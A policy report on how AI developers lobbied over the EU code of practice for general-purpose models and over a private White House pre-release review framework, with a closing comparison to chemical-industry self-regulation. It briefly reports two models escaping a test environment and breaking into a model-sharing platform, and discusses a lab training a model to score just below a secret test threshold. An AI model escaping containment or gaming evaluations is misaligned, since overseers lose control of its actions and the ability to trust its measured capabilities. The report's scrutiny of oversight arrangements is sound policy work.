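The most useful of the companies' papers is *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025), written jointly by model developers and marked "confidential" on every page. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry in Berlin on 25 February 2025, according to the German Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). Another entry in the Lobbyregister (2025) shows that Microsoft sent the economics ministry its own comments on 10 February and 8 April. The companies had reason to lobby Berlin about a text written in Brussels because Germany sits on the AI Board, the body of member states that had to approve the code alongside the Commission.

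| | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright checks on third-party data | Outside evaluation of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 draft | On the list of systemic risks that developers must assess | Reasonable efforts to check that datasets comply with copyright law, including due diligence before a contract | Outside assessors, with deep access to the model |
| Developers' joint request | Take it off the list | Delete | Make it optional and limit access |
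| March 2025 draft | Optional | Reasonable efforts to find out whether web crawlers obeyed websites' instructions | Still required |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not a named risk, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights | No such measure | Required, with two exceptions |

The argument about discrimination was over whether it met the Act's definition of a systemic risk. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights, but only where the risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The developers thought discrimination didn't qualify because it depends heavily on how a company uses a model. For example, an employer might use a model to reject job applicants unfairly while a law firm uses the same model to summarise contracts. The Act also has separate rules for hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which had also fought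 over the wiretap standard, disagreed. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), it argued that such widely used models amplify existing harms, and that the Act itself cites international approaches that cover bias and discrimination.

The March draft gave the developers what they wanted. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that duties to assess risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe reported in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In a joint letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), campaigners objected that the draft had also made it voluntary to address the risk of models producing child sexual abuse material.

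Corporate Europe Observatory noticed that Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for discrimination to be taken off the list. A joint paper would explain that. But the joint paper also refers to an open question about removing discrimination in the chairs' own feedback form, which weakens the case against the companies. The chairs had doubts before the companies replied, so the companies may have decided the matter or may only have agreed with the chairs. Microsoft's own two-page summary, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025), doesn't mention discrimination, so the company probably cared more about other things.

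The final text restored part of what the campaigners had lost. Developers must assess four named risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each developer judges whether discrimination by its model is systemic.

On copyright, the March draft narrowed what developers had to check about data they acquired from others. Under the December draft, a lab buying a dataset that contained pirated books from a file-sharing site would have had to look into whether the data complied with copyright law. Under the March draft, it only needed to ask whether the crawlers that collected the data had respected robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. That check would not detect pirated books that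 had been obtained without crawling. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the March draft as a retreat from due diligence to "reasonable efforts", but the December draft also asked only for reasonable efforts, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

The final copyright chapter drops the check on data that a developer gets from others. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five measures in the chapter, and none covers such data. The joint paper had asked for this deletion, arguing that the check would make developers prove their innocence and that for many public datasets there is nobody to ask. The second point is fair. But an author usually can't tell whether a model's training data included a particular book, so without such checks the burden of proof falls on the person with the least information.

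The companies lost a related argument when they asked the drafters to narrow a ban on training with material from known piracy websites. The law firm William Fry, cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, found that the final version was stricter than an earlier draft, which had required only reasonable efforts to avoid such sites. Signatories' crawlers must now avoid these sites, but the code doesn't require signatories to check whether their data suppliers did the same.

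Outside evaluation matters most for the oversight of frontier models, and the companies fought hard over it. A lab can let evaluators use a model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, or give them "white-box" access to its inner workings. White-box access can help an evaluator find an ability that safety training has hidden, but it also gives more people a chance to steal the model. The joint paper called the deeper access in the December draft a "red line". It argued that outside assessment should be optional and that evaluators should have no right to publish their results. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper for the German finance ministry, Google warned that compulsory outside assessments would create bottlenecks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, lobbied for the opposite, as its entry in the Lobbyregister (2025) shows.

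After the March draft kept the requirement for outside evaluation, Microsoft objected again in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It argued that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing and that few qualified assessors exist. It proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed new risks, the developer lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. The final text kept the duty but lets a developer skip outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if a genuine search finds nobody qualified. Two of Microsoft's conditions therefore survive as exceptions, though Microsoft may not have been the first to propose them. Both exceptions need scrutiny because the developer itself makes the comparison and runs the search.

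### Did the threat not to sign work?

Meta's chief lobbyist and Google both cast doubt on signing in early 2025, while the chairs were revising the December draft. In theory, a threat not to sign can be powerful. In a hypothetical case where following the code would cost a lab €12 million and proving compliance another way would cost €10 million, the lab won't sign until the drafters cut the cost of the code by more than €2 million. But if staying out also means €5 million worth of extra questions and tests, the other route costs €15 million, and the lab will sign the code as it stands. The threat is strongest when officials haven't made clear how closely they will watch the companies that stay out.

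Its strength also depends on how badly officials want the signatures. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, of the policy group The Future Society, argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success". A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that the code would bring no "extra burden". The March draft then made its concessions on discrimination and copyright.

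The timing fits, but the companies weren't the only source of pressure. The Commission had already adopted deregulation as a goal and dropped a planned AI liability law. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris that February. The chairs also had their own doubts about discrimination, so it is impossible to say how much of the March draft resulted from the threat alone.

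Meta is a poor example of successful bargaining. Nemitz and Oueslati write that it announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it wouldn't sign, while the investigators describe its position as conditional on significant changes. Either Meta had already decided and no concession could have changed its mind, or it was bargaining and still refused to sign after getting several of the changes it wanted.

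Google signed the code but criticised its effect on European competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. The final text still required outside evaluators, and it kept harmful manipulation on the list of named risks, although Microsoft had asked to make it optional. The joint paper had called for deleting the measures on protecting stored model weights, arguing that existing rules already protected intellectual property. The final safety chapter has a whole commitment on security and requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The companies seem to have won most on the points where the drafters were least certain, but they signed despite their objections to the duties that matter most for catastrophic risks.

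Nemitz and Oueslati made a more serious charge on 30 June 2025, ten days before publication. They wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and shown the latest version of the text only to them. A company that sees the text can threaten to refuse to sign over a particular sentence, while everyone else is arguing about a three-month-old draft. The charge is plausible, but it comes from an opinion article that names neither the companies nor a source. The obvious test would be to compare the text the companies saw with the published code, but the Commission hasn't published the earlier text. The delay makes the question more pressing, since the code was due in May and came out three weeks before the legal duties began, as Andrews wrote in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

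Trade groups complained throughout that the code was too strict. Twelve digital associations called the March draft an encouraging but insufficient step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. By July, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the final text's flexibility and protection of trade secrets on its website in *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, found the text simpler than the early drafts but still thought its testing duties too broad and vague. Authors and other rights holders also objected, but for the opposite reason. They wrote in one of their *Joint letters* that even the December draft, which the companies thought far too strict on copyright, had moved further from the Act's aims than the draft before it.

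### The year without fines

During the grace period that ended in August 2026, the European Commission expected developers that released new models to "informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff. Developers also had to notify the office of any model with systemic risk. Signatories to the code had to send it their safety frameworks and a report on each such model through a secure platform. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

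Meanwhile, debate shifted from the code's wording to its interpretation. On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The office chairs the taskforce, and the Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum.

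The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that members discussed how information about models in real use could supplement the tests developers run before release. They also discussed what signatories should disclose about their web crawlers and about owners who have opted out of having their work used for training.

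Those are sensible subjects for a technical group. Monitoring after release is new to everyone, and a lab that has found a good way to spot misuse can save the others months. But what crawlers should disclose matters as much to authors and publishers as to developers, and the Taskforce is limited to signatories, which excludes authors, publishers, campaign groups and Meta. It therefore repeats the developers' workshops of 2025 without the working groups that ran alongside them. The Taskforce could also influence the next version of the code, since the AI Office will review the text at least every two years and share any update with signatories for their consideration.

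Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón describe this as a general feature of European AI policy. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, they argue that technology companies increasingly help implement the rules that govern them, which raises the risk of regulatory capture. The Taskforce fits that description well. Whether it serves the companies or the public depends on its decisions, and a public summary of each company's arguments, like those the FCC requires, would make that much easier to judge.

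### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now go as far as restricting a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), but it began with information requests in August. On 1 September it confirmed that it had written to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

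One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and went especially to developers that had skipped the voluntary dialogues or hadn't published a summary of their training content. So cooperating during the grace period did help developers, as Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid would predict, while those that had stayed away received formal letters. At least nine of the recipients hadn't signed any part of the code, unless the list of signatories has grown.

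Mätzler found the "simple request for information" more complicated than its title suggests, partly because it presumed that companies had either signed the code or met its three chapters in some other way. Published accounts up to early December describe requests but no fines. Law firms took notice of the Commission's draft procedural rules of March 2026 because the deadlines for a company's defence will matter a good deal if the AI Office opens formal proceedings.

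The informal year had at least one apparent failure. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI had signed the code, which included a promise to report serious incidents, and could easily have contacted the office directly. It may have done so privately without Benifei's knowledge, and he had a political interest in a tougher regulator. But if he was right, close contact with a lab didn't ensure that the lab told officials about a serious incident.

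The Commission has since opened channels that don't depend on the labs' goodwill. Anybody can now complain directly to the AI Office about a suspected breach, such as a lab ignoring an author's opt-out. Companies that build on a model can report its developer for inadequate documentation, and people who work with AI developers can confidentially pass on information, such as news of a stolen model. The office's small staff will have to choose which reports to pursue.

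## What did American labs and the White House settle in private?

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for reviewing frontier models before release but kept the document private, whereas the drafts and final text of the European code are public. Outsiders know about the framework from a signed presidential order, a leaked draft of that order, a few official statements, and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The table separates these kinds of evidence.

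| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Officials brief Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans to vet models | Unnamed sources |
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with three more labs | Official announcement |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of an order that allowed up to 90 days of review | Trump's remarks and a leaked draft; unnamed sources on who changed his mind |
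| 2 June | Trump signs a version that allows up to 30 days | Published text |
| June | Officials restrict new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Press reports |
| Before 1 August | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI comment on a draft of the framework | Unnamed sources |
| 4 August | Companies review the finished framework at the White House | Unnamed sources on its contents |
| 29 September | Companies sign an accord with Trump | Signed commitments |
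| 16 October | Politico publishes a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress | Leaked text |

### The testing agreements

In the spring of 2026, CAISSI was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

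The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and do related research. Developers may also give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions let testers look for abilities that safety training would otherwise hide.

CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements at the same time. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it did so to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan. A spokesperson called the new versions "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding) in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is unclear which terms changed. About two weeks later, the announcement was no longer on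 the Commerce Department's website, according to Gold and Holmes in CNN's *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

### The order Trump didn't sign

The administration came into office opposed to AI regulation. Its attitude changed after Anthropic developed Mythos and gave it only to a small group of companies. Anthropic said the model could exploit security flaws at an unprecedented pace. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, held two private meetings about such models, one with technology and security firms and the other with trade groups, according to two people quoted in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

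Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at about the same time. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which relies partly on the New York Times, lists the options under discussion, including a formal government review of all new models and a system that would give the government first access but no power to block a release. *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) reports that the same office briefed a larger group on 19 May, including cloud providers, chip companies and banks. The guests named in these accounts were all companies or trade groups.

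Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft in full. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". Gold and Holmes, citing two unnamed sources, reported that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

The length of the review window mattered to both sides. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, accept that 90 days is a real disadvantage to a participating lab, because it will ship later than labs that don't participate. They also cite a policy analyst who observed that labs had recently released six models in three months. If all six had used the full 90 days, officials would have had an average of six models under review at any time, compared with two under a 30-day window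 and about one under a 14-day window. A small testing unit therefore had its own reason to prefer a shorter window, although that would also leave less time to find and fix problems.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the companies' executives. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

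The rest comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI "czar" in March but still advised him, reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory. According to Gizmodo, Politico also heard a simpler explanation, that too few of the top chief executives could attend.

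Most of the labs in the talks didn't want this outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). So weeks of meetings with those labs, trade groups and banks apparently had less influence than a few late calls from people who disliked the result. The usual remedies for private lobbying would not have made these calls public, because people who phone the president, unlike those who phone the FCC, don't have to file a public summary.

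Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that cancelling the order wouldn't keep the government out of AI development. They expected officials to keep asking labs for access, but case by case and without settled terms, which is what happened the next month.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June without a ceremony. The May draft had leaked, so the two texts can be compared. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The signed order cut the review window from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

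That comparison casts doubt on some of what unnamed sources said about the negotiations. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source credited Sacks with obtaining the 30-day window, keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, had also pushed for a clause that ruled out mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and limited to advanced models, and it contained the licensing clause word for word. Sacks may have won those points earlier, but of the four, only the window changed between the draft he opposed and the order Trump signed.

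Sean Cooksey, a BGR executive and former lawyer to Vice President Vance, called the order "a minor win for the tech industry". In his view, Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. The 30-day window is also more than twice as long as the 14 days some companies wanted.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The agency's director sets a classified threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will cross that threshold. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two choose which trusted partners get the model next. This early access is meant to let partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure,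 fix weak points before attackers have a similar tool.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the lab plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe them instead as a period before public release. Suppose a lab plans to give a model to its partners on 1 July and release it to the public on 1 September. The government could get access from 1 June under the signed order, and from 2 April under the May draft. Officials would see the model months before the public in both cases, but the signed order gives them much less time before the partners get it.

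The order has no provision for what happens if the tests go badly. Officials can't order a delay, and the lab doesn't have to fix anything. British officials had the same problem with Huawei, where a centre kept finding defects that nobody was obliged to repair.

The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". It didn't require them to consult anyone else outside government, invite public comments or publish the result, so the private drafting that followed complied with the order.

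### How voluntary was it?

The licensing clause only stops officials from reading that section of the order as permission to create a licensing scheme. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the government used an export-control directive in mid-June to force Anthropic to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access customer by customer. Google said in July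 that it had also given the government early access to a new model.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that the result was a kind of soft compliance system. The programme was voluntary in name, but a company could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security risk. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for its criteria and to question the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

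Parrillo's account of guidance suggests that a lab will keep a promise to the White House if the government can hurt it in some other way, and after June the labs knew that it could. A lab may share a model early under the framework in the hope of avoiding a sudden directive after launch, and it could easily think that chance worth a 30-day delay. The labs could decline to take part, but some of them had just seen what officials could do without their consent, so the word "voluntary" is a poor guide to how much influence they had.

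### Three labs and a draft

The Financial Times reported on 1 July that officials and companies were negotiating the framework, including benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director then reportedly sent a draft of it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that the three labs gave feedback on a draft before the 1 August deadline.

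Semafor's sources gave a different account on 4 August, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details of the framework that officials were about to present. Both accounts can be true if the three labs saw an earlier draft but not the final version. In that case, they would not have known that morning which of their edits had been kept.

It was arguably reasonable to start with these three companies. They were the most likely to build a covered model soon, and working out how to store another company's unreleased model safely requires that company's help. But officials probably learned less from joint edits than they would have from three separate replies, because each lab had reason to keep its secrets out of a text it shared with competitors. Telecommunications companies that lobbied through trade associations had the same reason to withhold information.

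Officials could have asked for comments on the joint edits from someone with different interests, such as a bank that expects AI-assisted attacks or a developer of open models, but no account mentions them doing so. They already had contacts at both kinds of company, because the May briefings had included banks and Reflection AI.

### The meeting on 4 August

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the first three. The next day the National Cyber Director's staff met representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources also mentioned several smaller companies, while other reports said smaller firms were mostly left out. Both accounts may be right, since inviting a few smaller firms would still leave out most of them.

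What the framework contains is known only from people who attended or heard from those who did. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms.
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are out.
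- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees' access is limited.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- Companies should submit models that are close to release, not early versions.

The third item is ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thought it might refer to the lab's own employees, who would then have to stop using their model while the government examined it. That would be a strong safety measure, because labs often use a model internally for months before release, and rules for AI have mostly ignored that period. But the published June order asked for protection against leaks and insider risk when the government has access to a model. This favours a second reading, in which the limits apply to government employees and mainly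 protect the lab's property. Anyone with a copy of the framework could settle the question.

The fifth item also has a safety drawback. A nearly finished model gives officials the most accurate picture of what the public will get, but they receive it after the lab has planned its launch. Any serious repair will then be expensive, and the lab will be inclined to argue about whether it is needed.

Reports disagree on whether the companies accepted the framework. Nolan wrote that attendees agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Forlini couldn't establish whether the text was final.

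### Why leave out open models?

A check before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones, because a lab can't recall weights that anyone can download. Excluding open models also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington, though their developers would have been very unlikely to volunteer them for an NSA test.

Companies with an interest in open models had access to officials. Nvidia's staff attended the meeting, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned together against early restrictions. They argue that open models help defenders and keep a few closed labs from dominating the market.

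None of this shows that they obtained the exclusion. The administration was already reluctant to regulate, and a programme in which the government helps choose who gets a model first doesn't suit models released to everyone at once. It also isn't clear that the exclusion helps open developers. Some told Nolan's publication that customers might prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them, while others saw fewer hurdles as an advantage. An open developer that wanted a review apparently didn't know whether it could ask for one.

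### Objections from both sides

Smaller companies mainly complained that they couldn't judge whether to join without seeing the terms, and people in the industry told Semafor that some might stay out for that reason. This is an odd result for a voluntary programme, which can grow only by persuading companies to take part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

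Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. On 9 September, it and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter to Trump (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework, but ask for its standards, structure and operational details. They warn that sharing the text only with the largest companies may enable regulatory capture, and point out that Congress is writing its own AI legislation without having seen the administration's rules.

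Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar demand because he had the opposite worry. He expected "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach and called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". His institute signed the September letter, as did the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and left-leaning campaigners such as Public Citizen.

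Thierer and the safety groups can't both be right about what the framework contains. One that lets companies ignore bad results would be too weak to worry Thierer, but one that officials enforce through export controls could be as burdensome as he fears. The published text would do much to show which side is closer to the truth. A few worked cases would also help, because unclear terms such as "national security risk" leave most of the decision to whoever applies them.

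The government has said little about why it hasn't published the framework. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework wasn't classified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. Officials reportedly also told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

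The strongest argument for secrecy concerns the tests. An attacker who knew the threshold would learn which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and a lab that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, much as German banks lowered their risk estimates. But the June order lets officials share the assessments with developers, so keeping them from the public does little to stop a lab from gaming them. It also isn't obvious why an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency conducts a review, how a company applies, or what happens when officials find a problem.

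Outsiders also lost an existing way to judge whether CAISI's testing was any good. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. OpenAI had released another model, Astra, by then. None of the accounts up to that date identifies a model that the government reviewed under the finished framework. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror the reviews officials were already carrying out. If it did, completing it may have changed little for the three leading labs.

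### The September accord

On 29 September several companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

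Unlike the framework, this is a public promise with a date, and anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has an auditor. It also improves on the SEC's voluntary programme, which let investment banks' internal auditors do work meant for outsiders. But the order of the deadlines is strange. The companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, when the text may not exist yet. An auditor can use that month to learn how the company works. But a company could also pick a lenient auditor and then argue for standards that the auditor already finds acceptable.

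The accord's effect depends largely on what the auditors report and to whom. Huawei also paid for its own inspection, but a board led by a British official wrote and published the findings. If the auditors report only to the companies that hire them, the accord will mainly produce advice for managers. A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty, though after the events of June it might expect other consequences. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, isn't one of the six companies in the accord.

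### What the labs proposed for themselves

The labs were also trying, some more openly than others, to shape the law that might replace these arrangements. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. It also used anticipatory compliance as a lobbying strategy, encouraging similar laws in several states. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, expected Congress to adopt the states' common approach as a national rule sooner than it would write one from scratch.

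Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

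The first provision would make it hard to act on a serious risk before it is imminent, when acting would do the most good. There is also a case for the provision, especially for Anthropic, because the government took its models offline in June under criteria that senators couldn't get explained. A court hearing would at least force officials to give their evidence. Allowing unlicensed evaluators involves a similar trade-off. It would prevent the shortage of qualified assessors that Google and Microsoft predicted in Europe, but a lab could hire an evaluator that knows very little.

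The clause on state laws was harder to defend. As recently as August, 高 had said that Anthropic opposed any federal law that cancelled the states' safety laws without being at least as strong. When the bill leaked, the company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The drafting may have been careless, but either way the leak changed the text, because critics could point to a specific sentence and the company had to respond. The joint edits to the White House framework have not faced this kind of scrutiny.

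Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, suggested an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. Of the proposals, this most resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's members fund it, so it can hire people who know the business without waiting for Congress to provide the money.

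FINRA has authority because most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it. It can fine or expel a member, and an expelled broker generally can't keep dealing with the public. A body that only verified audits that labs had volunteered for would copy FINRA's funding without its power. To give it that power, Congress would have to require membership or attach something valuable to it, such as the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed. An industry body would also need directors from outside the largest labs, or the three companies that edited the framework together would end up supervising everyone else.

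### What the government gained

The labs' early access programme with the government began two years before the framework, so the framework did not introduce testing before release. By August 2026 officials had added three more labs to the programme, brought in the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks, and obtained a say in who gets a dangerous model first. Even 30 days' notice helps to defend hospitals, banks and utilities if someone uses the time to repair software. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate those repairs.

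Private drafting was also fast. Officials finished the framework 60 days after the order, whereas the EPA took more than five years on average to take a toxic air rule from first work to final text. A public rule on the same subject would probably still have been at the comment stage when GPT-5.6 came out. Speed is the strongest argument for the White House's approach, but it doesn't explain why the text stayed private after it was finished.

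The government's power to keep a model off the market came from export law, which predated the talks. Responsibility for the reviews also became less clear, because in August the National Cyber Director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading them jointly. A lab that gets a worrying result might not know whose objection counts, and if something goes wrong, Congress won't know whom to question.

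A lawsuit may end some of this secrecy. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued in early September to enforce its request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. If the group wins, outsiders will be able to read the definitions and see whether officials planned any response to a failed test. They would still need the draft sent to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' edits, to learn what the labs changed.

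## Does preparing early make companies safer?

If the lawsuit over the White House framework succeeds, outsiders will learn what the labs agreed to do, but not whether they do it. AI companies have made most of their safety promises since 2023, so there has been little time for results to show. American chemical companies made similar promises in 1989, but they also had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so researchers could compare the promises with the emissions.

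### Responsible Care

Public opinion of the American chemical industry collapsed in the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which every member had to adopt. The pollution code required a company to keep reducing its waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and after ten years the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

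King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally release for its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual releases were above or below that estimate.

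Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme, and members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts while non-members were cutting faster.

King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. When they compared each company only with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully than others in the early years.

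Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year on average, so this amounts to losing three to four years of progress.

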